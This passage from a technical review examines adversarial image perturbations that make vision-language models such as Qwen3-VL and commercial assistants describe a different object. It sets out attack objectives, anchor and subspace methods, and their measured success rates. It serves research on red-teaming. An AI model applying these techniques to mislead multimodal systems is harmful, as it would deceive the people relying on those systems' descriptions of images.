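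SADCA also pushes the image away from its own meaning and pulls it towards others, using captions of random other photographs. The least similar captions worked slightly worse than random ones, unlike the distant prototypes, but the differences were small in both cases. Li and colleagues tested the images on large vision-language models by asking whether the picture showed what its caption described. GPT-5 answered no for 78.6% of the altered images, but also for 23.9% of the unaltered ones. The questions about altered images also used captions that SADCA had altered, so some of those answers may be correct for the changed question. A detailed caption also becomes false if one detail changes, so the correct answer can be no even if the dog is still there.

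### Does moving towards the target remove the original?

Even if an embedding is a single point, moving it towards the target may not move it away from the original, so an attack may need a separate push. The first movement guarantees the second only under several assumptions, and most of them fail in some cases.

It assumes that the image starts at the anchor for the original meaning. This is true if the anchor is E(x), since any movement then lowers the cosine from 1. It isn't true if the anchor is a caption, and an attack that aims at another sentence can move the image towards captions in general, including the original. AttackVLM reaches a cosine of 0.57 with the target sentence, and two arbitrary captions have an average cosine of 0.51. If the rest of the image's embedding were unrelated to the original caption, the image's cosine with that caption would still be about 0.57 × 0.51 =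 0.29, close to the 0.31 of a good natural match. The figures come from different experiments, so the estimate is rough, but it shows that an image could approach the new caption and stay just as close to the old one.

The reasoning also assumes that the two meanings have nothing in common. Dogs and cats do, and even the embeddings of unrelated images have a component in common in CLIP. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, measured embeddings before scaling them to length one and found that they aren't centred on the origin. The average image embedding was 0.94 times as long as the typical deviation from it. This implies an average cosine of about 0.94² / (0.94² + 1) = 0.47 between two arbitrary images. Common subjects lie closer to the average than rare ones, so they share even more. Much of this overlap has no meaning, since Liang and colleagues found the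 same crowding when they fed random noise into the encoders. The overlap still keeps the cosine with the original well above zero, even if the dog has completely gone.

A tight budget may stop the embedding before it reaches the target, and a point halfway between two unit vectors is fairly close to both. If the anchors have a cosine of c with each other, the halfway point has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each. For the dog and cat of the example, c is 0.6 and the result is 0.89. Kang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised CLIP, the embedding of a picture of two objects lies in the direction of the sum of their separate embeddings, which is the halfway direction. An attack that stops halfway may therefore produce the embedding of a picture with both a dog and a cat in it. The proof is only a guide to the real CLIP, because it assumes that the embeddings of all objects sum to roughly zero,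 which conflicts with Levi and Gilboa's measurements.

Finally, the reasoning assumes that the victim's language model works from a single embedding of the image. The model receives many patch embeddings, and some can move to the target while others stay where they were. The position of the pooled embedding therefore can't show whether the original meaning is gone, which has to be judged from the model's answers.

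### TokRA and the test for complete replacement

*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) measures injection and removal separately. Its attack, TokRA (token-level representation alignment), is a white-box attack on the victim model. The images didn't have to work on other models or survive compression, so the results show how small a change can replace a meaning under ideal conditions but provide little evidence about attacks on commercial systems.

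The main victim is Qwen3-VL. Its language model receives four sequences of visual tokens, which the team calls streams. One is the usual input, from the last layer of the image encoder. The other three come from earlier layers, and the model adds them inside the first layers of the language model, a design known as DeepStack. TokRA resizes the target picture to match the original, so that token i covers the same area in both. With f_s,i for token i of stream s, N for the number of tokens in a stream and x_t for the target picture, the objective is

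maximise (1/4N) Σ_s Σᵢ cos(f_s,i(x + δ), f_s,i(x_t)) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attack's objective has no term for the original meaning, so the attack can remove that meaning only by pulling every token towards the target.

The team formed 469 pairs of photographs from 102 categories, ranging from closely related subjects to very different ones, and gave each photograph a one-word label such as "dog". For every altered image, it asked Qwen3-VL four questions, each in a new conversation: what the main object is, what the image shows in one sentence, whether it contains the target and whether it contains the original. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the answers. The one-sentence description doesn't count towards the strict test, because the model is free to choose what to mention, but it still has to be valid language. Each image ends up in one of four states:

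| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Degeneration | At least one answer isn't valid language |
| Source retention | The answers are valid, but the model doesn't confirm the target |
| Partial replacement | The model confirms the target, but doesn't name it as the main object or doesn't deny the original |
| Complete replacement | The model names the target, confirms it and denies the original |

The target usually appeared well before the original disappeared. The older Qwen2.5-VL, which has no DeepStack, behaved in much the same way:

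| Perturbation budget | Qwen3-VL: target confirmed | Qwen3-VL: complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL: target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL: complete replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

On Qwen3-VL at 4/255, partial replacement occurred in 42.4% of the images and was more common than complete replacement. Checking only whether the target was present would have given a success rate of 80.6%. At 16/255, complete replacement reached 72%.

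The TokRA confirmation rates probably include some false positives, because they aren't corrected for images in which the model already reported the target before the attack. *InfraPatch* (2026), a study of attacks on infrared images, excludes such images. A weak comparison attack gives a rough idea of how common the false positives are. At 1/255, it barely affected Qwen3-VL, which denied the original in only 0.4% of cases but still confirmed the target in 8.1%. The strict test is less prone to false positives because the model must also name the target without prompting. The TokRA team also didn't check its single judge against people, and on LLaVA-1.5 the attack didn't converge in the number of steps allowed.

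Videos needed even less change than photographs. In a test on 128 pairs, complete replacement succeeded for 35.9% at a budget of 1/255, while it almost never succeeded for photographs at that budget. The videos came from a different collection with fewer categories, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference.

As a baseline, the team also optimized images for an output string, maximizing the probability that Qwen3-VL answers a question about the main object with the target's label. The baseline's rate of complete replacement stayed near 24% from 4/255 to 16/255. It did better than TokRA at getting the model to name the main object, the question it was optimized for, but worse on the free description and on denying the original. At 4/255, 44.3% of its images were partial replacements, and a larger budget made few of them complete. A model can answer "cat" to one question while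 most of what it receives from the image still indicates a dog.

The other comparison attack, an adapted version of PA-Attack, failed in the opposite way. The model denied the original for 7.5% of images at a budget of 4/255, rising to 30.9% at 16/255. At every budget, the model named the target as the main object in less than 1% of cases, and complete replacement stayed at zero. On video at 16/255, the model denied the original in 74.2% of cases and named the target in 3.9%.

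Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar removed both the prototype and the push away from the clean image, leaving only a weighted pull towards the target picture, so their result isn't a test of the real PA-Attack. It is more interesting for the argument about moving towards the target, because an objective with only a target term weakened the original meaning without adding the target's. The output-string objective, which also has no term for the original, mostly added the target meaning without weakening the original. We therefore can't tell from an objective's terms which of the two it will do.

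Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar argue that TokRA succeeds at removal because it pulls every token towards the target, which suppresses what the token held before. Their own comparison at 4/255 doesn't fit this explanation well. Aligning only the three DeepStack streams gave 50.1% complete replacement, compared with 38.2% for aligning all four streams and 12.6% for aligning only the main stream. So removal doesn't require the attack to align every token. The adapted PA-Attack may have failed partly because it works only on the last layer of the image encoder and so doesn't target the DeepStack streams directly. It also differs from TokRA in its optimizer, its weights and the size of the images.

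### Semantic fusion

When some of the original meaning survives, Qwen3-VL tends to combine it with the new meaning in one story, and rarely describes two conflicting images. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar call this semantic fusion. In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps to match a picture of a tabby cat, and the model described the cat lying on the steps. In another, they altered a scene from a film to match a video of someone peeling a potato. The model described a person peeling something with a knife, but kept the woman, the outdoor setting and the watermark from the film. When asked for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which was in neither video.

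Whether fusion counts as a semantic transition, a movement from the original meaning to the target meaning, depends on what the evaluator took the original meaning to be. The cat on the steps passes the strict test because the original was labelled "dog" and the dog is gone. If the original meaning was "a dog on sunlit stone steps", half of it remains. For some attacks, keeping part of the original would be the intended result. *ADVEDM* (2025), for example, can add an object while keeping the rest of the scene, and it uses a weighted blend of the original and target embeddings as an anchor.

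The cat on the steps seems best described as a complete transition of the subject and a partial transition of the scene. The film example is only partial even by the strict test, since the model didn't name the target. But someone who read only the description would get a false account of the video, so a failed replacement can still mislead. The four outcome states don't measure fusion, because three of the questions concern one-word labels or the main object and the fourth asks for only a short sentence. The team asked for detailed descriptions only for the examples it chose to show, so its results don't establish how common fusion is.

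## From a single reference to a region of embedding space

A photograph of a tabby on a sofa specifies the sofa as well as the cat, and the sentence "A photo of an elephant" may specify little beyond its own wording. An attacker who would accept any cat needs a semantic region, which is a set of embeddings that the attacker treats as sharing a meaning, rather than a single vector. Attacks build these regions from weighted sets of anchors, from the neighbours of a target picture or from a subspace.

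### Why one reference may be too narrow

*SGHA-Attack* uses several references to reduce both unwanted content, like the sofa, and overfitting to the surrogate encoder. *One Attack to Fool Them All* also identifies overfitting as a problem and attributes it to the use of a single final-layer representation.

In *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026) show a typical failure. They used Chain of Attack to alter a picture of a piano to match a picture of a horse. The altered picture matched the horse on the surrogate, but GPT-5 still described a piano. They also tracked the similarity between altered images and their targets during several attacks. AttackVLM, which has one fixed anchor, quickly reached an extremely high similarity on the surrogate but succeeded on only 3.0% of images against GPT-5. Their own attack, Progressive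 Semantic Infusion (PSI), ended at a moderate similarity and succeeded on 78.6%. The two attacks differ in many other ways, but AttackVLM's low success rate shows that getting very close to one anchor on the surrogate is not enough for an attack to work reliably against GPT-5.

### Weighted anchors in SGHA-Attack

SGHA-Attack starts from a target sentence. A text-to-image model generates a pool of pictures from it, and the surrogate encoder ranks them by their cosine similarity with the sentence. The attack keeps the K closest pictures as anchors. With t for the embedding of the sentence and r₁ to r_K for the embeddings of the pictures, each anchor gets the weight

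w_k = exp(cos(r_k, t)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(rⱼ, t)/τ)

This function, called softmax, turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how much the weights differ: a low temperature gives most of the weight to the best match, and a high one makes the weights nearly equal. With v for the embedding of the altered image, the anchor loss is

minimise 1 − Σₖ w_k cos(v, r_k)

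Take a toy embedding with four coordinates, for cat, sofa, lawn and snow, in which "a cat" is (1, 0, 0, 0). The pool yields three anchors: a cat on a sofa, (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), a cat on a lawn, (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0), and a distant cat in snow, (0.4, 0, 0, 0.92). Their cosines with the sentence are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 0.2, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. At the much higher temperature that SGHA-Attack uses, they are 35%, 33% and 32%. The attacker could move the image to several places, which would get these average cosines:

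| What the new embedding represents | Lawn picture alone | Three anchors, unequal weights | Three anchors, nearly equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain cat | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| An empty sofa | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| An empty lawn | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Bare snow | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

If an attacker used only the lawn picture, an empty lawn would score higher than a cat. With all three anchors, a cat would score clearly higher, because the cat is the only thing all three pictures contain. This works only if the backgrounds vary. If the picture generator put every cat on a sofa, averaging would keep the sofa too.

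For vectors of length one, the weighted sum has a simpler form:

Σₖ w_k (v · r_k) = v · (Σₖ w_k r_k)

So the loss pulls towards one point, the weighted average of the anchors, just as the push-pull objective of Chain of Attack amounts to a single new anchor. Strictly speaking, SGHA-Attack defines a better-placed point rather than a region. An objective that accepted any cat would reward similarity only to the nearest anchor, whereas the average rewards similarity to all of them at once.

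Because the weights are nearly equal, softmax weighting gives almost the same result as a plain average. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so at SGHA-Attack's temperature even the largest possible difference would give one anchor only about 1.5 times the weight of another. The choice of which pictures to keep matters much more than their weights.

SGHA-Attack also matches the anchors' features at several intermediate layers of the encoder, again as a weighted average, and compares the image with the sentence at those layers. Its ablation, a test that adds or removes one part at a time, starts from the sentence alone. These are the rates at which a language model judged that the victim's caption matched the target, at a budget of 8/255. The second column comes from AttackVLM's version with one generated picture, in the same set of tests:

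| Victim model | Sentence only | One picture only | Sentence and several pictures | Sentence and intermediate layers | Sentence, several pictures and layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 48.2% | 72.1% | 83.2% | 84.9% | 88.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 70.6% | 82.8% | 83.3% | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| LLaVA | 27.6% | 61.0% | 66.1% | 92.9% | 96.2% |

On LLaVA, adding the anchors to the sentence raised the rate by 38.5 points, but most of that gain probably came from using pictures at all, since a single generated picture without the sentence already reached 61.0%. Using several pictures instead of one added 11 points on UniDiffuser, 5 on LLaVA and less than 1 on BLIP-2, and some of that difference may come from the sentence, which was used only with the several pictures. Matching intermediate layers helped more on LLaVA than the anchors did, but the ablation doesn't separate the two effects because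 the layer matching also uses the averaged anchors.

A test that varied the number of anchors on UniDiffuser supports this. The similarity between captions and target sentences was 0.697 with AttackVLM's single picture. SGHA-Attack raised it to 0.742 with one anchor and to about 0.77 with its preferred number, so more than half of the improvement didn't require more than one anchor. The score fell slightly when more anchors were added, which the paper attributes to less relevant pictures entering the set.

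### Neighbours of the target picture in M-Attack-V2

An attacker who starts from a target picture can look for similar pictures instead of generating them. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in M-Attack-V2. In every round, its predecessor, M-Attack, takes a random crop from the altered image and another from the target picture, and matches the two. Cropping the target in effect moves the anchor, since one round might match the cat's face and the next a corner of the sofa. The crops therefore sample a region around the target, but indiscriminately.

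M-Attack-V2 replaces most of this cropping with auxiliary anchors. CLIP searches a collection of photographs for those whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity with the target picture. With r₀ for the target's embedding and r₁ to r_P for its neighbours', the objective for one piece of the altered image is

maximise cos(v, r₀) + (λ/P) Σₚ cos(v, rₚ)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the neighbours. In the main tests, their combined weight was less than a third of the target picture's, so the average stayed close to the target. The attack still transforms the target and its neighbours slightly in each round, and it averages the gradients from several pieces of the altered image. In M-Attack, the cosine between the gradients of successive rounds was nearly zero, so one round hardly reinforced the next. In M-Attack-V2, the cosine rose to about 0.2.

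#### The drift bound

Zhao, Li and colleagues justify the neighbours with a theorem about drift, the average distance between the anchor in a given round and the embedding of the unaltered target picture. It has three assumptions:

- The encoder E is Lipschitz with constant L, so ‖E(a) − E(b)‖ ≤ L ‖a − b‖ for any images a and b.
- The neighbours' embeddings lie at an average distance of at most d from the target's (d is the paper's δ).
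- A random transformation changes an image by an average pixel distance of at most α for M-Attack's crops, and at most α′ for the milder transformations of M-Attack-V2, where α′ is much smaller than α.

The first and third assumptions give a drift of at most Lα for a crop of the target. For a neighbour, the distance has two parts, one from the transformed neighbour to the original neighbour and one from there to the target. The triangle inequality adds them up:

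drift of a crop ≤ Lα
drift of a neighbour ≤ Lα′ + d

The neighbours have the smaller bound if d is less than L(α − α′). But a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the drift is smaller, and both bounds are probably too loose to be informative. AttackVLM raised an image's cosine with a sentence by about 0.43 with changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the pixel distance is then at most 12.2, so L must be at least 0.43/12.2 = 0.035. If a crop typically changes each value by 0.25, its pixel distance is 97 and Lα is at least 3.4, which is more than 2, the largest possible distance between two vectors of length one.

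The third assumption is doubtful too, because the mild transformations include mirror flips. A flipped photograph looks almost the same to a person, but most of its pixels have changed, perhaps by as much as in a crop. The paper also estimates the distance d as 2(1 − cos), which is the squared distance. At a cosine of 0.8, the formula gives 0.40, while the actual distance is 0.63. The idea that similar photographs make steadier anchors than random crops is plausible, but the theorem adds little to it.

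#### Results on commercial models

The main test used 100 pairs of original and target pictures at a budget of 16/255. GPT-6.1 Sol compared the victim's description of the altered image with the target's, and a similarity of at least 0.3 counted as success. The last column uses a stricter test, in which the description has to contain every keyword that people had chosen for the target:

| Victim model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, all keywords |
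|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% |

The team repeated the comparison with 1,000 pairs on five models, not including Claude. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 53% of pairs against GPT-6 Astra and 52% against GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 28% and 26% for M-Attack. The advantage of the whole method is therefore well established, but how much of it comes from the neighbours is less clear, because M-Attack-V2 also changed the surrogates, the gradient averaging and how it carries gradients over from earlier rounds.

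#### The ablation against ordinary variation

Zhao, Li and colleagues name two main sources of improvement, the auxiliary anchors and averaging over pieces of the image. Removing the averaging lowered success by 11 points on GPT-6 Astra and 14 on GPT-6 Luna, a related model. Removing the auxiliary anchors as well lowered it by 19 and 26 points in total, so the anchors seem to account for another 8 and 12. Removing only the anchors lowered the share of Astra's descriptions that passed the loosest keyword test from 79% to 75%.

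These differences are about as large as those between repeated measurements of the full method. On GPT-6 Astra, the full method scored 60% in the main comparison, 68% in the ablation and 69% in a test of different step sizes, using the same step size as the main comparison. On GPT-6 Luna, it scored 76%, 58% and 72%. The commercial models generate their answers with some randomness, which may explain part of this variation. Even without that randomness, testing 100 pairs would leave a margin of error of about ten points either way, so an effect of 8 points on Astra could easily be due to chance.

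Varying the region didn't reveal a clear effect either. With one to five neighbours, success on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed between 58% and 71%. Tripling the neighbours' weight changed success by at most 10 points. By comparison, adding two non-CLIP surrogates raised the rates from 60% to 73% and from 61% to 75%. The auxiliary anchors may well help, but showing this would require testing the attack on the 1,000 pairs with and without them.

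The team also reran SGHA-Attack on the same pairs, and it succeeded on 2% of images against GPT-6 Astra, 3% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 1% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. This isn't a fair test of weighted anchors, because the generated pictures that SGHA-Attack used as anchors were never released. The rerun used the code's fallback, which takes the target picture as the only anchor. That anchor always has a weight of 1, so the attack aims at a single reference instead of a region.

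SGHA-Attack's own tests on commercial models also differed from the rerun by combining its objective with M-Attack. The combination reached 79% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5, compared with 47% and 7% for M-Attack alone. The rerun averaged the objective over three encoders, apparently without M-Attack's cropping. Its low scores show that this version fails on current models, but not whether it would have succeeded with a proper anchor set.

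### A subspace in VCP-Attack

Averaged anchors specify where the image should go, whereas a subspace specifies which kinds of movement count. In *VCP-Attack*, Zhao, Du and colleagues collect positive references, which show the target, and negative references, which show the original, then apply principal component analysis to the embeddings of both sets and of the altered image. This analysis subtracts the average embedding from each one and finds the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.

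If U is a matrix with the first d directions as its columns, the projection of an embedding z is

z′ = Uᵀz

which keeps only d coordinates. The attack compares projections rather than whole embeddings. It pulls the altered image towards the positive references and pushes it away from the negative ones that are most similar to it, and it recalculates U from time to time as the image changes.

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, "a dog" was (1, 0) and "a cat" was (0.6, 0.8). With these two references, the only direction of variation runs from the dog to the cat, (−0.45, 0.89). The analysis counts only movement along this direction, so all embeddings with the same projection onto it are equivalent. Together they form a region that extends indefinitely at right angles to that direction, whereas an average of the references is a single point.

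Whether the directions have meaning depends on the references. If the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors, the first component may well distinguish indoor from outdoor settings. Principal component analysis only finds variation, whether or not it is meaningful, although the abstract calls the subspaces "semantically meaningful".

The team's evidence concerns whether different encoders agree on the leading directions. They embedded the same 1,000 images with eight surrogates and compared every pair, using ten directions each. For encoders m and n, the alignment is

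Align(m, n) = (1/d) ‖UₘᵀUₙ‖²

where the squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries. It is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The explained variance is the share of one encoder's variation that remains after projection onto the other's subspace.

| Ten directions from each encoder | Alignment | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| With the most variation | 0.598 | 0.168 |
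| With the least variation | 0.115 | 0.0035 |
| Chosen at random | 0.0095 | 0.0098 |

The team can't have computed the formula as written, because the encoders' embeddings don't all have the same number of coordinates. The plot labels suggest that they compared the scores of the 1,000 images along each direction, which makes more sense. If so, an alignment of 0.598 means that the main ways in which the images differ are largely the same across encoders. That would help an attack to transfer, since a movement that is important in one encoder's embedding space would also be important in another's.

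The second column is less impressive. One encoder's leading directions capture only 17% of the variation in another, though this is far more than random directions capture. The figures also don't establish that the shared directions are the ones an attack needs, because they come from a fixed general pool, whereas the attack fits its subspace to a small set of references for one particular change. Two encoders could, for example, share a direction that separates indoor from outdoor scenes but not one that separates cats from dogs.

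VCP-Attack succeeded on an average of 94.2% of images against seven open models and 83.1% against three commercial ones, according to a judge that only had to choose between the target and the original. Replacing the subspace with a learned, curved alternative, which compresses the embeddings with a small neural network, lowered the average on the open models to 90.9%. Dropping the negative references lowered it to 86.2%, so the push away from the original mattered more than the choice between the subspace and the curved alternative.

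Zhao, Du and colleagues also varied the number of references, and their results are the clearest evidence that larger sets help. The success rate was 89.4% with five positive and five negative references, 92.3% with ten of each, and 94.2% with fifty of each. These figures are averages over seven models, with 1,000 original images, so the increase is probably real, but it is modest given that the attacker needs ten times as many references.

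### Moving targets in Progressive Semantic Infusion

PSI doesn't use a set of pictures but moves the anchor during the attack, from the main object in the target picture to the picture as a whole. It adds noise to the original image and then removes the noise in steps with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures. At each step it also nudges the image towards the current target region. Counting down from step t\* to step 1, the box around that region is

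box(t) = (t/t\*) × object's box + (1 − t/t\*) × whole picture

If the tabby takes up the width from 40% to 80% of the picture, then halfway through the attack the box extends from 20% to 90% and includes part of the sofa. PSI also picks a few random areas of the altered image, uses the surrogate to find the one most similar to the target region, and changes only that area. The attack therefore starts with the cat and brings in the sofa once the altered image has begun to resemble a cat.

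Yao and colleagues used M-Attack on GPT-5 to test whether an attack succeeds more often with a simple target. The success rate was 81.4% when the target was a crop of the main object, 76.2% when the crop was extended halfway to the full picture, and 73.8% with the full picture. They suggest that CLIP's embeddings mix objects together when a picture contains many. A simple target may also make the success test easier to pass, since a picture of one object has a simpler caption to match.

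The ablation of "progressive alignment" doesn't isolate the effect of moving the target. Removing it cut PSI's success on GPT-5 from 78.6% to 22.8%, but the ablated version used one fixed objective, so it lost the local regions as well as the gradual change from object to picture. M-Attack, which matches random pieces in no planned order, reached 73.8%, so most of the drop probably comes from losing local matching. Keeping the local regions but no longer choosing the most similar area lowered success by only 7 points. PSI also repaints the image without a fixed limit on each pixel, which complicates comparison with attacks that have a perturbation budget.

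### Areas without a clear meaning

If some parts of embedding space mean "cat", other parts may mean nothing at all. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Mutual-modality Adversarial Attack with Semantic Perturbation*, make this claim about attacks that simply push an image away from its original features. Such an attack, they argue, may leave the features in "areas without clear semantic meaning", where they are less likely to mislead other models. Their remedy is to use text anchors. Along with other terms, their loss includes

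‖v − t_far‖² + max(0, m − ‖v − t_true‖²)

The first part pulls the image towards the label least similar to the original image. The second part pushes the image away from the correct label until the squared distance between them reaches a margin m.

Ye and colleagues did not measure whether an embedding has a meaning, and the indirect evidence is weak. They trained the attack on CLIP and tested it on ResNet-50, an image classifier. When the attack used all the loss terms but not a later stage that adjusts the wording of the labels, ResNet-50 still classified 54.3% of ImageNet validation images correctly. Removing the text-anchor term made the attack slightly weaker, raising accuracy to 55.7%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, removing the term made the attack slightly stronger, lowering accuracy from 55.2% to 52.0%. If the anchors kept the features out of meaningless areas, doing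 so had no consistent effect on the attack's strength.

The claim that an area has no meaning is also hard to state precisely. A classifier that assigns each embedding to its nearest caption gives every point on the sphere a label, so by that rule no area lacks meaning. A better definition might be that an area has no meaning if no ordinary image has an embedding near it. By that standard, the images that Sabour and colleagues matched to a guide picture kept a meaning, while those they altered only to get a wrong label didn't.

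In related work on transfer, Yao and colleagues scored altered images from several attacks for naturalness, based on how confident a classifier on top of the surrogate remained under small disturbances. Against GPT-5, 14.7% of low-scoring images succeeded, compared with 36.2% of medium-scoring and 52.3% of high-scoring images. This fits the idea that an attack should stay in the region where ordinary images are. But a classifier is also confident when an image strongly resembles one thing, so the score may partly measure how well the attack made the image resemble its target.

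### The surrogate picks its own anchors

SGHA-Attack uses the surrogate to select the pictures that best match "a cat", then alters an image until it is similar to those pictures according to the same surrogate. The encoder under attack therefore also determines which pictures represent a cat. M-Attack-V2 retrieves its neighbours with one of the CLIP models it attacks, and PSI uses its surrogates to choose which parts of the image to compare.

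This can cause errors because the encoder's similarity scores are unreliable, which also makes the attacks possible. AttackVLM's altered photographs scored as more similar to an unrelated sentence than pictures that illustrated the sentence. If one of those photographs got into SGHA-Attack's pool, the selection rule would rank it first. Less extreme errors are more likely in practice. If the encoder associates cats with striped cushions, the rule would favor pictures with striped cushions, and the optimizer would then exploit the same association. The similarity scores would be high at both steps despite the error.

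The circularity is only partial, because the surrogate can select only from the candidates it gets. SGHA-Attack's pool consists of pictures generated from the target sentence, and most of them presumably show the target. The generator isn't fully independent, though, since early versions of Stable Diffusion encode their prompts with CLIP's text encoder. M-Attack-V2 searches ordinary photographs, which excludes adversarial images, but the photograph nearest to a target image of a tabby on a sofa may not contain a cat. The other surrogates in its ensemble don't help select the photographs, so they should dilute the errors of the one that does. VCP-Attack's references seem to come from labelled classes, so people decided which pictures show the target, but its subspace depends partly on the altered image itself.

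The victim model provides an outside check on the attack. If GPT-6 Astra describes a cat, the anchors were good enough, however they were chosen. Circular selection therefore doesn't cast doubt on the success rates, but it undermines the claim that the region means "cat", because anchors can make the attack succeed without representing "cat" accurately. To test that claim, an attacker could compare the surrogate's choice of pictures with choices made by people or by an encoder trained without text, such as DINOv2. Neither SGHA-Attack nor M-Attack-V2 reports such a comparison.

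### When "cat" becomes "animal"

A wider region allows for more variation among cats, but a region that is too wide also includes other animals. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for being an animal and one for each species, so that a cat is (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), a dog is (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and a horse is (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6). The average of the three, scaled to length one, has a cosine of 0.87 with each of them and 0.92 with a plain "animal", (1, 0, 0, 0). Averaging reduces whatever the anchors don't share, which helps when that is incidental, such as a sofa in the background, but not when it helps identify a cat, such as whiskers.

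More than half of the anchors can be wrong before the nearest concept changes. Suppose a share p of the anchors are cats and the rest are spread evenly over a great many other species. Before scaling, the average's similarity is 0.64 + 0.36p with a cat and 0.8 with "animal", so the average is closer to "animal" only when p falls below 44%. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but real anchor sets seem to tolerate a similar share of wrong pictures. When Zhao, Du and colleagues replaced half of VCP-Attack's references with pictures from unrelated classes, the success rate fell only from 94.2% to 89.1%. Unrelated pictures point in many directions and largely cancel out, whereas dogs in a set of cats would all shift the average in the same direction.

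This tolerance makes the attack robust, but because of it, a high success rate doesn't show that the region was the right width. SGHA-Attack limits its number of anchors because adding more lowered the caption scores, not because the extra pictures were no longer examples of the target. For M-Attack-V2, 60% of GPT-6 Astra's descriptions were similar enough to the target's description to pass, but only 20% contained all the target's keywords. The missing words may concern the setting rather than the subject, so the gap doesn't prove that the victim model identified an animal instead of a cat.

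The pass mark of 0.3 wouldn't reliably catch that mistake. Yao and colleagues told their judge to give scores from 0.3 to 0.5 for a related theme without high similarity. If the victim model answered "a small furry animal", that description might well pass whether the attacker's anchors meant "cat" or only "animal".

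## Changing one object or the whole scene

An attacker who wants a model to identify a dog as a cat must also decide what happens to the rest of the picture. Most attacks described so far replace the whole scene, or at least do nothing to preserve it. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026), a paper about hiding single objects, notes that attacks on vision-language models often destroy the overall meaning of the image. A user who asks a second question about the picture may then notice that something is wrong.

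Jang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Replace-then-Perturb*, give the example of a photograph of books, alphabet blocks, pencils, a drawing and an apple. The attacker wants the model to report a baseball instead of the apple and to keep correctly answering questions about everything else.

### What a pooled embedding can't specify

The simplest attack pulls the pooled embedding of the image towards the embedding of "a baseball". A toy embedding with coordinates for apple, baseball and table shows what goes wrong. The original photograph is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the attacker wants (0, 0.6, 0.8). The last column uses an anchor that includes the table, such as a picture of a baseball on a table:

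| What the new embedding represents | Vector | Cosine with "a baseball" | Cosine with a baseball on a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apple on a table (unaltered) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A baseball on a table | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| A baseball alone | (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| An empty table | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.80 |

With the short sentence as the anchor, the best result is a baseball without a table. The longer anchor fixes this, but the unaltered photograph already scores 0.64 against it, and removing the apple without adding a baseball raises the score to 0.80.

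Even a perfect match wouldn't determine where the objects are. In the toy example, a baseball under the table has the same coordinates as one on top of it. Real pooled embeddings contain some layout information, but they have no separate part for the apple's position that an attacker could change while keeping the rest fixed.

Jang and colleagues tried to turn the number 31 in a photograph into a safety helmet, using a sentence as the anchor. As a typical side effect, LLaVA's output also mentioned a person's head, presumably because helmets usually appear on heads.

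### An edited picture as the anchor

Replace-then-Perturb first makes the picture that the attacker wants the model to see. A segmentation model finds the pixels that match the words "an apple". The program blanks them out, and an image generator fills the hole according to the prompt "a baseball". The result, x_t, is an ordinary edited photograph with a visible baseball. It serves only as the anchor, and the attack changes the original photograph within the usual budget to

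minimise ‖F(x + δ) − F(x_t)‖

where F gives the patch embeddings without the summary vector. The patches that show the table are nearly the same in both pictures, so the objective also rewards leaving them alone.

The team tested this on LLaVA-1.5 with 100 photographs and 1,001 questions. The answer should change with the object for 499 of the questions and stay the same for the other 502. An answer to one of the 499 passed if it was at least as similar to the answer about the edited picture as to the answer about the original. At a budget of 16/255, 43% to 52% of these answers passed with the sentence anchor, depending on how the team measured similarity, and 49% to 55% passed with the edited picture and the same optimizer. At 4/255 and 8/255, the sentence anchor was slightly better.

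A new optimizer, Contrastive-Adv, had a larger effect, raising the rate at 16/255 to between 63% and 65%. It applies random transformations to the pictures and pushes the image away from the original's patch embeddings. An answer unrelated to either picture would pass about half the time, so all these rates probably overstate how often LLaVA reported the new object.

The evidence on the other 502 questions is weak. Jang and colleagues reported only rankings because all methods produced answers almost equally similar to the correct ones. The edited picture had an average rank of 1.24, Contrastive-Adv 1.29 and the sentence anchor 1.35, where 1 is best. The edited picture led the sentence anchor by 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53% of direct comparisons. Contrastive-Adv may do slightly worse than the edited picture because its push also acts on the table, which the attack is supposed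 to preserve.

### Source words and target words in V-Attack

In V-Attack, the attacker supplies two words, such as "dog" and "cat", instead of an edited picture. The program then searches the image for the parts that match the first word.

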